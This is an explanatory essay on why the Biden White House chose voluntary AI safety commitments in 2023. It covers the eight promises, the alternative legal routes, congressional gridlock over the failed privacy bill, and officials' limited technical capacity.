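# Why the Biden administration chose voluntary AI commitments in 2023

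## What seven companies promised in July 2023, and what else the White House could have done

The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 are eight promises that leading technology companies made to the White House about how they would test, protect and report on their most advanced AI models. President Joe Biden announced them on 21 July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven were building generative AI, systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound on request. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration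 Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

No act of Congress backed the promises, and a company that broke one faced no fine. There are five competing explanations for why the administration chose voluntary commitments. Government staff may have known too little about the technology to write rules for it. The president may have had no statutory power over it, or Congress may have been too gridlocked to pass a law granting that power. The models may have been advancing too fast for any approach that took longer than securing promises. Or the companies may have gotten the arrangement they wanted.

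### The eight promises

The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a few pages long and groups the promises under safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. The tests would cover whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, can find and exploit holes in software, can control physical equipment or copy itself, and discriminates. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum they would found or join.

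Under security, the companies promised to guard the weights of models they had not released. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies would give access only to employees whose jobs require it and run a program to detect insider threats. They would also offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report flaws.

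The remaining four commitments concern trust. The companies would mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or a record of origin, and supply tools for checking whether their own system had made a given piece of content. They would publish a report with each significant new model on its capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety test results. They would prioritize research on bias, privacy and other harms to society. The last commitment, which places no restriction on the companies, was to build AI to help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

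*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O’Brien for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out some gaps in the commitments soon afterwards. The watermarking promise does not cover text. No clause covers how a company should decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, a practice on which Meta and most of the others disagreed. The companies also promised to red-team their models, but did not explicitly promise to act on alarming results, for example by holding back a model that does badly.

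### Which models the promises covered

A frontier model is one at or beyond the highest capability available at the time. The model-specific promises of July 2023 applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports therefore did not cover any chatbot the public was using on the day of the announcement. A company could also release a new model weaker than GPT-4 without having to report on it.

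That threshold would have imposed very little on the September signatories, most of which were not competing to build the strongest model. The later text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares each new model with the signing company's own most advanced one. It is also looser in places, since it makes red-teaming subject to privacy law and "contractual obligations", and companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

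In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said the companies would implement the commitments immediately, but neither version of the commitments sets a deadline. The public reports cover new models. No company has to report to anyone, including the government, on whether it is keeping its commitments, and there is no inspector or penalty. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

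The White House and the companies worded the commitments loosely, which made compliance hard to judge. To score the sixteen signatories, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairings of company and question, and they agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The paper names ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. Such ambiguity also gives a company plenty of room to claim compliance.

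### The other courses open to a president

A new statute could have required everything in the commitments and more. Passing one takes a majority of the House, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. In 2023 Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate.

An agency rule can bind companies as firmly as a statute. To issue one, the agency must already have statutory authority, which is the power an act of Congress gives an agency or the president to compel someone to do something. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the procedures the agency must then follow, which normally include publishing a draft and allowing time for public comment.

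An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it needs no vote. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, another paper from Congress's research service, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. A later president can revoke it. An order also takes time to prepare, while a promise needs only the consent of the people making it. Drafts of an order go to the interested agencies and then to government lawyers, commonly through at least three rounds of comments.

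The government could also have enforced existing laws. In April 2023, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, writing for four agencies in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, declared that existing law applies to AI as it does to anything else. The White House cited the statement approvingly a week later in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, had already forced firms to destroy algorithms trained on data that they should not have collected, and it opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023. If a company publicly promised to test its models and then did not, the FTC might also have a deception case, which would give the voluntary commitments a little legal force. But agencies can enforce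 a law only when someone has violated it, and consumer law does not require a developer to check a model for weapons knowledge before releasing it.

The White House could also have set AI requirements for federal contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* traces this power to a 1949 act that lets the president set procurement policies he considers necessary for "economy" or "efficiency". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Biden to use this power in the spring of 2023. Its report, *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that every federal contractor assess its AI tools against the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

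A purchasing condition on AI under the Procurement Act would have invited a lawsuit with an uncertain result. Biden had relied on the same act to require Covid-19 vaccination among contractors' employees, and Bloomberg Government's *Vax Mandate Orders Muddy President’s Procurement Act Authority* reported in May 2023 that four federal appeals courts had split over whether he could. Some judges feared that a broad reading would let any president pursue almost any policy in the name of efficiency. The mandate expired before the Supreme Court could settle the question. A purchasing condition would also have reached only companies that wanted federal contracts.

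Finally, Biden could have done nothing, which would have required no authority, staff or agreement. The companies would have kept following their own policies, with no shared public document to hold them to.

A president can take several of these courses at once. In the July fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration announced that it was already developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. It also promised draft guidance on how federal agencies buy and use AI. The question is therefore why the companies' commitments came first and why nothing firmer came with them.

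### What each explanation predicts

Technical capacity, in the table below, means the staff, skills and tools that a government needs to understand and test AI models itself.

| Explanation | If it is true, we should see | It loses ground if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little technical capacity | Officials hold back even where they have legal power, and hire experts and build tests first | They impose detailed technical requirements with the staff they already had |
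| No statutory authority | Officials bind companies wherever a statute lets them, and stop where the statutes stop | They leave a clear power unused |
| A gridlocked Congress | The White House seeks a bill and fails to get it | It never seriously asks for one |
| The need for speed | Firmer steps follow within months | The promises stand alone for years |
| Company preference | The text tracks what the firms already did | The text forces changes that the firms resisted |

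More than one of these explanations can be true, since agencies lacked authority partly because Congress had not acted. It had never granted them general power over frontier models. Even the Center for American Progress, while pressing for immediate action, conceded that there might be no general authority to regulate AI tools. Three days after the announcement, Michael Depp of the security think tank CNAS (2023) concluded that going beyond nonbinding measures would take an act of Congress and international agreement. "No authority" and "gridlock" can therefore describe the same fact, but they have different implications for the powers that a president already holds. If authority was the real limit, officials should have used every one of those powers, whereas the gridlock explanation is consistent with their using those powers or not.

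Some of the tests in the table are weaker than they look. A major bill was likely to fail in a divided Congress regardless of who wanted it, so its failure proves little. Evidence of effort, such as a draft text or political capital spent on a vote, is a better sign. Quick follow-up is also ambiguous. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT expected binding requirements to "take time" and saw the commitments as a measure of accountability in the meantime, which is the simplest form of the speed explanation. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* lists regulation of industry among the order's methods. Firmer steps within about a hundred days fit the need for speed, but if they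 went exactly as far as existing statutes allowed, they fit the lack of authority just as well.

Company preference is the hardest explanation to test, because people disagreed from the start about how much the promises changed. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported a White House official as saying that the promises would in some cases depart from the companies' status quo. Good Morning America (2023) quoted the White House as saying that they were "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing". Robert Seamans of New York University's business school thought that some of the promises were "likely already being done". In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender suggested that the vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. She also guessed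 that the White House felt "stymied by the split Congress", which is another of the five explanations.

Wang and colleagues' scores weakly suggest that the commitments reflected company preferences. On public evidence up to the end of 2024, the seven July signatories met 69% of the indicators on average, and the eight September signatories met 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's business practices, which is plausible because those companies were present when the White House settled the wording. But the July group also included some of the richest companies in the world, with more staff to write up what they do, and scores from 2024 don't show what a firm was doing before it signed.

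Officials who knew little about the technology would also have copied the leading firms' existing practice, because they would have had no independent idea of what else to ask for. So commitments that match what companies already did are evidence of weak technical capacity as well as company influence. Proof that the White House made a particular demand and then dropped it under pressure would distinguish between these explanations. Such proof is hard to find because officials and executives negotiated the commitments without public deliberation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes.

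### What officials said in 2023 and what they said later

Little of the bargaining is on the public record, so much of the evidence about motives is officials' own statements. How much weight a statement deserves depends partly on when the official made it.

The text published in July 2023 described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Biden called for "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" and promised executive action in the weeks ahead. On a press call the day before the announcement, an official said the action under development would involve "more of a government role", according to The Washington Times (2023). In an NPR interview included in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to use "every lever that we have in the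 federal government" to enforce the commitments, and added, "we do need legislation."

None of these statements mentions a lack of expertise in government. The omission proves little, since an administration is unlikely to announce, beside the leaders of seven companies, that it does not understand their products. Zients also had a reason to make the levers sound stronger than they were, because a company is more likely to keep a promise if it thinks it can be punished for breaking it.

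Former officials can speak more frankly, but they also know how events turned out and have reputations to protect. The White House's description of the commitments changed within a year, while the same people were still in charge. It called them a "first step" in July 2023, "an important bridge to government action" in September, and "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in July 2024, when there was still no federal statute. The 2023 wording is better evidence of intent because officials chose it before they knew what Congress would do. It suggests that the administration saw the commitments as an interim measure, though the 2024 wording alone might suggest that it had wanted them as a lasting foundation.

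Later accounts are most credible when the speaker admits something unflattering, such as that the White House did not know what to ask for. Accounts that flatter the speaker need support from a document or action dating from 2023.

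## 2021 to mid-2023: a stalled Congress and White House principles without legal force

During the first two years of Biden's term, Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, holding the Senate through the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Congress came close to passing one broad law on how technology companies handle people's data in that time, but the bill failed in late 2022. When the White House turned to AI companies a few months later, that bill was the most recent test of whether Congress would pass such a law.

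### The privacy bill of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have let companies collect and use personal data only if they reasonably needed it to provide what a customer had asked for, or for one of seventeen other permitted purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would also have barred most companies from using such data to discriminate by race, gender or sexual orientation. The largest data holders would have had to assess the harms their algorithms might cause and send those assessments to the FTC. The FTC and the states could have enforced the law, and after two years injured individuals could have sued.

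The act would have given a federal agency a legal right to see how big companies judged the risks of their own algorithms. It did not address biological weapons or stolen model weights, so it would not have made the July 2023 commitments redundant.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. The committee's Democratic chairman, Frank Pallone, and its senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, sponsored the bill together, and the Republican Roger Wicker promoted it in the Senate. They had compromised on two issues that had blocked earlier bills. Individuals would get the right to sue, which business disliked, and in exchange the federal law would override most state privacy laws.

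California had passed its own privacy law in 2018 and had an agency to enforce it. In August 2022 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House that the bill's "sweeping preemption", meaning its override of state law, would "significantly weaken" Californians' privacy. A few weeks later, California gained the support of Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco and, as Speaker, decided which bills reached the House floor. She promised to work with Pallone on a solution, but the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement "a potential death knell".

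Californians probably had little to lose from the federal privacy bill. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, which argues for the bill, cites a comparison of 25 features of the bill and California's law by three advocacy groups that also liked the bill. The groups rated the federal bill stronger on 14 features, California's law stronger on two, and the other nine about equal. California did have one reasonable worry, which was that the federal bill allowed new rules only on particular subjects, while the state's own agency could write new rules as technology changed.

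Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and had a privacy bill of her own, also opposed the bill. In June 2022 she said it had "major enforcement holes". According to IAPP's *Cantwell's opposition stymies federal privacy law prospects* (2022), she also said that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had indicated there was "no way" the Senate would take it up.

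After the November 2022 elections, privacy advocates and industry groups made a last push for the outgoing Congress to pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Roll Call (2022) reported that Pelosi's opposition made their success less certain. Brookings thought the House would probably pass the bill if she allowed a vote, but she never did. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

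Republicans helped write this bill, and senior Democrats stopped it in 2022 while their own party controlled both chambers, so it did not fail because the two parties blocked each other. A bill could have broad support in both parties and still fail because one or two people in key positions objected.

### How hard the White House pushed

Tim Wu, a law professor who worked on technology and competition policy in Biden's White House until January 2023, spent part of his time there on the privacy bill. In an interview in Hendrix and Rand's *The Problem with the "Big" in Big Tech* (2023), he recalled colleagues saying that passing it should be like "pushing on an open door". He said that Apple, the Chamber of Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the Republicans were all in favor. He concluded that "our party failed", and blamed the defeat on "turf battles" among Democrats and on California's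 wish to protect its new agency.

Wu is a credible source on who stopped the bill, because a Democrat has no obvious reason to invent his account. He is less reliable on how hard the White House tried, since he was part of that effort. Outsiders saw less effort. Fortune (2022) described Biden's remarks at a technology event that September, days after Pelosi's statement, as mostly "pleasing platitudes that lacked specificity". Biden made his most prominent appeal after Republicans had taken the House. In The Wall Street Journal on 11 January 2023, he asked Congress for "serious federal protections for Americans' privacy", as IAPP's *US president calls on Congress to pass federal privacy legislation* (2023) reported.

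Propp (2023), in *Biden's call to modernize US tech policy would pay transatlantic dividends*, thought this timing had "generated skepticism" about the White House's commitment. The two accounts are compatible, since staff such as Wu may have worked hard on the bill in 2022 while the president stayed out of a quarrel between Pelosi, Cantwell and Pallone, all of whom he needed for other things.

After the bill died, work on privacy moved to regulators and states, which could act without a vote in Congress. Fortune (2023) expected the FTC to propose rules on data collection that year and several states to press ahead. After Biden's article appeared, McMorris Rodgers, a leading House Republican, said that the White House should work with Congress on privacy instead of acting alone through the executive branch, according to Communications Daily. Her objection came months before anyone had negotiated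 over AI, and it included an offer to work with Biden on at least one bill.

### A divided Congress and its AI bills

Like the privacy bill, two competition bills ran out of time, according to Propp. One would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Versions of it cleared both chambers' judiciary committees with bipartisan support, but neither chamber's leaders held a floor vote. Wu later counted 39 congressional hearings since 2017 on social media and children's mental health, none of which had led to a law, according to IAPP's *How US Congress is failing children by its legislative inaction* (2023).

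Congress passed some laws about AI in these years but did not agree on any requirements for companies. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, found at least 75 bills in the 2021–22 Congress that dealt substantially with AI, six of which became law. The laws she describes direct or fund federal agencies to train the staff who buy AI, keep an inventory of how each agency uses it, and support research and standards. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have had the FTC require companies to assess their automated decision systems, did not pass.

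From January 2023, a bill had to pass a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. By June, members had introduced at least 40 bills with substantial AI provisions, by Harris's count, and Congress had enacted none. There were fewer distinct proposals, because many bills had the same text and were introduced in both chambers.

Most of the AI bills in Congress in 2023 would have changed little for a company training a large model. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University who kept a running list of that year's bills on generative AI, called the collection "a scattered approach" in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023). One bill would have created a bipartisan commission to recommend how to regulate AI. Another would have created a task force on the government's own use of AI, and a third would have commissioned a study of how to hold AI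 systems accountable. Two senators wanted the health department to assess whether AI could help someone develop a pathogen. Another bill would have required political advertisements to disclose AI-generated images.

Senator Michael Bennet proposed a new agency with power over digital platforms. Lenhart doubted that this power would extend to chatbots, because the bill defined a platform mainly as a service that connects users with one another or with sellers.

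She also noted that none of the previous Congress's bills had specific provisions on red-teaming general-purpose AI. The first proposal she listed for licensing models like GPT-4 came from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley in September 2023, and it was an outline, not a bill. So in July the White House had no well-developed bill to endorse that addressed the same issues as the commitments. It could have written one, or waited for the Senate's leader to do so.

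### Schumer's framework and his timetable

In April 2023, Schumer announced that he was preparing a plan for AI legislation. In a press release, Senate Democrats promised "a new regulatory regime" to prevent "potentially catastrophic damage" and said that "we must move quickly". Fox News later noted that Schumer had intended to refine the proposal "in the coming weeks".

Schumer presented his SAFE Innovation framework on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The name stands for security, accountability, protecting the country's "foundations" and explainability (CSIS, 2023). Security covered threats from hostile governments and threats to American workers' jobs. Accountability meant stopping companies from exploiting children, addicts or artists. The foundations were chiefly democracy and elections. Explainability meant that users should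 be able to learn, in simple terms, why an AI system gave an answer.

Schumer said little in the speech about how to reach these aims. On innovation, which he called the plan's "North Star", he asked how much the federal government should intervene and whether it needed to at all. Lenhart judged that the framework "lacks reference to concrete policies".

Schumer also proposed a series of "insight forums", beginning in September, with developers, researchers, critics and labor representatives. Committees would then write the bills. He argued that ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, were too slow for AI, and that by the time Congress acted the technology would "have evolved into something new". Three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, would help him lead the effort.

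Schumer refused to set a deadline but said that "months" would be about right, and he warned that "success is not guaranteed". Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023), published three days before the White House announcement, concluded that comprehensive legislation was unlikely to move before 2024. In three months, Schumer's estimate had gone from weeks to the following year. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he was still saying "months" in late October.

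The delay had less to do with party conflict than with lawmakers' ignorance of AI. Axios reported that the forums were partly meant to let senators ask basic questions without looking foolish. Schumer said that even experts weren't sure what lawmakers should be asking. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bill for an AI commission, said there was "much we as members of Congress don’t know about AI", in a statement quoted by IAPP. In October Schumer still reported no partisan fight over AI, though as of the summer of 2023 Congress had not yet written anything for the parties to fight over.

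The White House planned to act without waiting for Congress. In the week of Schumer's speech, Fortune (2023) reported that Zients's office was developing actions for the government to take on AI "over the coming weeks".

### Guidance that nobody had to follow

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and cannot regulate companies, published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five principles that companies were free to ignore. Winters (2022) lists them in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*. AI systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should respect privacy. People should know when a system is being used on them and be able to turn to a human instead.

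According to the National Law Review's summary, the safety principle was that developers should consult experts and affected communities, test a system before deploying it, reduce the risks they found and keep monitoring it afterwards. The first of the July 2023 commitments, to red-team models, was therefore a narrower version of what the White House had recommended nine months earlier, but this time seven named companies publicly agreed to it.

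The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had a misleading name. It stated that it created no legally enforceable rights, and it was not government policy. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) suggested that the administration had chosen a nonbinding paper "potentially recognizing the difficulty" of getting a law through the next Congress. This was speculation, but the firm wrote it before the midterm elections and the release of ChatGPT, so hindsight about the 2023 commitments can't have influenced it. The firm also expected federal agencies to use the blueprint as a guide when exercising their existing powers.

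The second document was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 26 January 2023. NIST is a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards and does not police companies. In the framework, NIST advises any organization that builds or uses AI to decide who is responsible for the risks, work out what could go wrong in a given use, measure those risks and deal with the most serious first. Organizations can adopt all, some or none of the framework.

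Congress ordered NIST's framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and asked for it to be voluntary. This counts against the idea that the executive branch resorted to voluntary measures when Congress failed to act. Harris describes a November 2020 memorandum in which President Trump's budget office also encouraged agencies to rely on voluntary standards for AI. The same memorandum told agencies to set out what legal authority they had over AI, but by August 2023 few seemed to have published a full answer.

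Both parties, and both Congress and the White House, had therefore been treating AI as a matter for guidance since before Biden took office. In the spring of 2023, officials responding to ChatGPT had many voluntary instruments to draw on but no binding federal rule written for general-purpose AI. That habit probably made voluntary commitments the obvious first step, whatever anyone thought of a bill's chances.

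### Why the White House sent no bill

The administration does not appear to have drafted an AI law and asked Congress for a vote, as it could have done if it wanted a law and Congress was the only obstacle. In July its fact sheet promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, and the official quoted in Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* spoke of coordinating with efforts in Congress to create a "legal and regulatory regime". Neither mentioned a White House draft. Three months later, Schumer said senators were still working on legislation and would soon discuss it with the president. The White House may have privately suggested wording to friendly members of Congress, as administrations often do, but there is no sign of a public proposal from the president, and a private draft would have put little pressure on Congress.

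The administration had reasons not to propose its own AI bill. Schumer controlled the Senate's agenda and had taken the lead on AI himself, so a competing White House bill would have meant a conflict with the person who could schedule a vote on it. He was also trying to keep AI outside "the typical partisan fights of Congress", and a bill with Biden's name on it would have been easy for a Republican House to attack. The privacy bill had also just failed, even though it had far more in its favor than an AI bill would have had: years of preparation, a 53–2 committee vote, and support from both business and civil rights groups.

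It was also unclear what a bill should contain. OpenAI and Microsoft had suggested licenses for the developers of large models, and Bennet had proposed a new agency. Wu, who was by then advising White House officials and Schumer's office, opposed both. In an interview republished by Data Center Knowledge, he called licensing "the death of competition" in most places and said a new agency might protect the companies already in the market. If Biden's former adviser disagreed with the leading proposals, the White House could not have expected to unite its party quickly around one of them. Uncertainty about the technology and how to govern it therefore helps to explain the lack of a bill, but that uncertainty was not limited to Congress.

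These reasons make it understandable that the White House sent no bill, but they don't show that a bill would have failed. Before July 2023, Biden had asked for a privacy law but not a law on frontier models. Only a weaker version of the gridlock explanation therefore holds, which is that officials expected Congress to take too long or to fail and planned around that. Their expectation was sound. Congress had still enacted no broad authority to regulate AI by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

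Some critics wanted agencies as well as Congress to act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called for enforceable rules from "Congress and federal regulators" in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

### Wanting to be seen to act

Emily Bender questioned the White House's motives, telling Tech Brew that officials "want to look like they’re doing something, but there’s no teeth here". Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy center at Berkeley, compared the United States, which was still relying on voluntary measures, with the European Union, which was about to pass a comprehensive law. Propp had already contrasted "Washington gridlock" with "Brussels action" in January, before AI was the main topic.

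Bender was guessing, and the split in Congress that she blamed was only six months old. The privacy bill had failed before the split. Her general point still holds, because a president who can't get a law passed, whatever the reason, has a motive to be seen acting. The companies' leaders came to the White House for the announcement, so officials did have an audience in mind.

But politicians can want to look active and also want a law. Schumer welcomed the commitments the day they were announced and said that AI still "requires legislation to build and expand on" what the White House had done. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that "some degree of regulation" was necessary. Neither senator treated the commitments as a reason to stop working on a bill, although neither had a comprehensive one ready.

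## Spring 2023: how much the government understood about the new models

Generative AI was a marginal subject in the White House until early 2023, when ChatGPT made it a central one. Several senior officials had to learn about the technology while deciding what to do about it. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report by Diamond, quoted a member of the government's National AI Advisory Committee who described a "wake-up call" inside the federal government. If the administration chose voluntary commitments because it understood too little to write rules, there should be signs of that in these months.

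### How senior officials learned about the models

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, demonstrated ChatGPT to him in the Oval Office. She described the meeting in a 2024 interview with Steven Levy of WIRED. Biden had recently joked with Bruce Springsteen about an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, so her team used the case for the demonstration. ChatGPT explained it as if to a first grader, wrote a legal brief about it and turned it into a Springsteen song. The team also generated a picture of Biden's dog sitting behind the presidential desk.

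Levy dates the demonstration to March 2023, but Diamond, writing less than three months after it, put it in early April. Prabhakar said the main change in Biden afterwards was in "his sense of urgency". In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she recalled that he immediately asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. The song about a river dispute could not help anyone answer the question about risks.

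Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the administration's AI strategy. That spring he invited Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up in 2018, to the White House. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, they told him that AI tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI could shake the foundations of American life. He repeated the three-second figure in an October interview with the Associated Press, which Fortune carried.

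So the official who led the work got part of his understanding from an advocacy group best known for criticizing social media. The group's independence from the AI companies made it a better source, but it had no laboratory for testing models.

Reed also chaired a regular meeting on AI for senior officials in the Roosevelt Room. Diamond reported that officials had been meeting two to three times a week since earlier that spring. The regulars included Prabhakar, the national security adviser, the director of the National Economic Council and the head of the office that deals with Congress. Prabhakar was the only one of them trained in the natural sciences, though the others had specialists on their staffs. In June an official quoted in MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI* gave a reason for the pace: "we don’t want to solve yesterday’s problem."

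Biden was open about needing help. On 4 May he dropped in on a meeting with the heads of four AI companies and said he hoped they could "educate us" on what would best protect society, the Associated Press reported. In June he met academics and critics of the industry in San Francisco and told them, "I have a lot to learn", according to coverage collected in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Francisco, California* (2023). Presidents say such things to guests out of courtesy, so the remarks are weak evidence of ignorance. The San Francisco meeting does show that he also heard from people outside the companies.

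Reed did not think a lack of technical knowledge should stop policymakers from acting. He said in the profile that the industry had "got away with a lot of stuff" by claiming to be complicated, and that policymakers needed only "a common-sense view" of what was good and bad about a technology. He was speaking about technology policy in general, and someone in his job would be unlikely to admit that he didn't understand the subject. Still, his statement is some evidence against the view that the White House chose voluntary commitments because it felt too ignorant to regulate.

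### What Zients told Axios on the day of the announcement

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Reed's boss, the chief of staff Jeff Zients. On 21 July 2023, the day the White House announced the commitments, Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* reported an interview in which he said the president would ask Congress for more authority and resources to monitor and regulate AI. He talked about levers and legislation both there and on NPR, but on NPR he did not explain what the legislation was for.

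Zients said the government needed a law to "build the capacity" to employ the experts it required, to give regulators power over the companies, and to "hardwire" the administration's measures so that they would last. Citing the government's slowness over social media, he said "we've got to move fast — we cannot chase this technology."

He named two areas of danger, one being national security, including biosecurity and cyberattacks, and the other covering scams, privacy and discrimination. He also had questions for the companies, such as how rigorous their security was and how fast they could introduce watermarking. In a separate interview, Reed told Axios that the government would "have to do a lot more" and that he thought the companies recognized this.

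In a single interview, Zients said that the government lacked experts, lacked regulatory authority and had to hurry. No other statement from the time supports three of the explanations so directly. Zients oversaw the AI work, and he spoke on the record before he could know what Congress would do. His remark about experts is more believable because it was unflattering to the government he helped run. He wanted Congress to supply both the experts and the authority, so a slow Congress would have delayed both.

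But Zients did not say that the commitments were voluntary because of these shortages. He was describing what should come next, and as a chief of staff seeking money and powers from Congress, he had reason to stress the lack of both. The administration showed less concern in its March 2023 budget request, which included only $5 million more for AI work at the standards agency NIST. The Trump administration had requested a $25 million increase for 2021. Officials must have drafted much of the 2023 request before ChatGPT changed their priorities, so the small sum may reflect bad timing.

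The government was also able to hire some experts without a new law. The October 2023 order started an "AI talent surge", and Prabhakar told Levy the following spring that "great people" were coming in. But money remained short, and Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) described agencies that were already understaffed when the order gave them dozens of deadlines. Money alone would not have filled every post. The White House had no chief technology officer, which Prabhakar blamed on the financial ties of people who work in technology. Levy found it hard to believe that nobody in the country was both qualified and free of such ties, but Prabhakar replied that her office had spent a lot of time searching without success.

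### What a binding rule would have required

If an agency had held the legal power in July 2023 to block the release of any model that would help someone make a biological weapon, using that power would have required a definition of the models covered, a test, a pass mark, and people to run the test and judge the results.

The government did not have a definition of the models a law would cover. The July commitments referred to the "current industry frontier", which is too vague for a law that a company could be punished for breaking. According to the profile of Reed, Biden asked his cabinet that summer to study, among other things, how to classify the power of emerging models. But this gap was fairly easy to fill. The October order set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which a developer knows without testing the model.

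Testing the models was much harder. At a cabinet meeting that summer, someone asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, and it couldn't. We can learn very little from that, because few people with bad intentions would ask so bluntly and give up after one try. Prabhakar made this point herself in August, when she told O'Brien (2023), in *Adviser Calls For AI Safeguards*, that people "routinely" break a chatbot's guardrails and that coaxing it into giving weapon instructions was a clear concern.

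A serious test would have to separate the stages of making a weapon, such as choosing an agent, obtaining it, growing it and spreading it. Testers would try to get useful help from the model with each stage, including by tricking it. Specialists in the biology would have to judge the answers, since a confident answer may contain errors that only they would notice. Testers would also need to compare the model's help with what the same person could do using a search engine and textbooks, because repeating a textbook adds little danger but correctly diagnosing a failed experiment might add a lot.

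No agency had such a test ready. On 7 September 2023, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk told a Senate committee that "we need to develop methods for assessing and red-teaming AI models" (*Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, 2023). The Energy Department's nuclear security laboratories were already working with companies to examine what models revealed about nuclear weapons. Turk listed biological weapons among the risks but described no similar project for them.

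The White House's plans for testing were also at an early stage. In May it announced that several companies would open their models to thousands of participants at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, that August. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official called this the first public assessment of multiple large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and said the government was still working to adapt red-teaming from cybersecurity. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that the event could be a novel way to test risks but would probably be less thorough than a long audit. A convention open to thousands of people is also poorly suited to testing how well a model explains the production of a pathogen.

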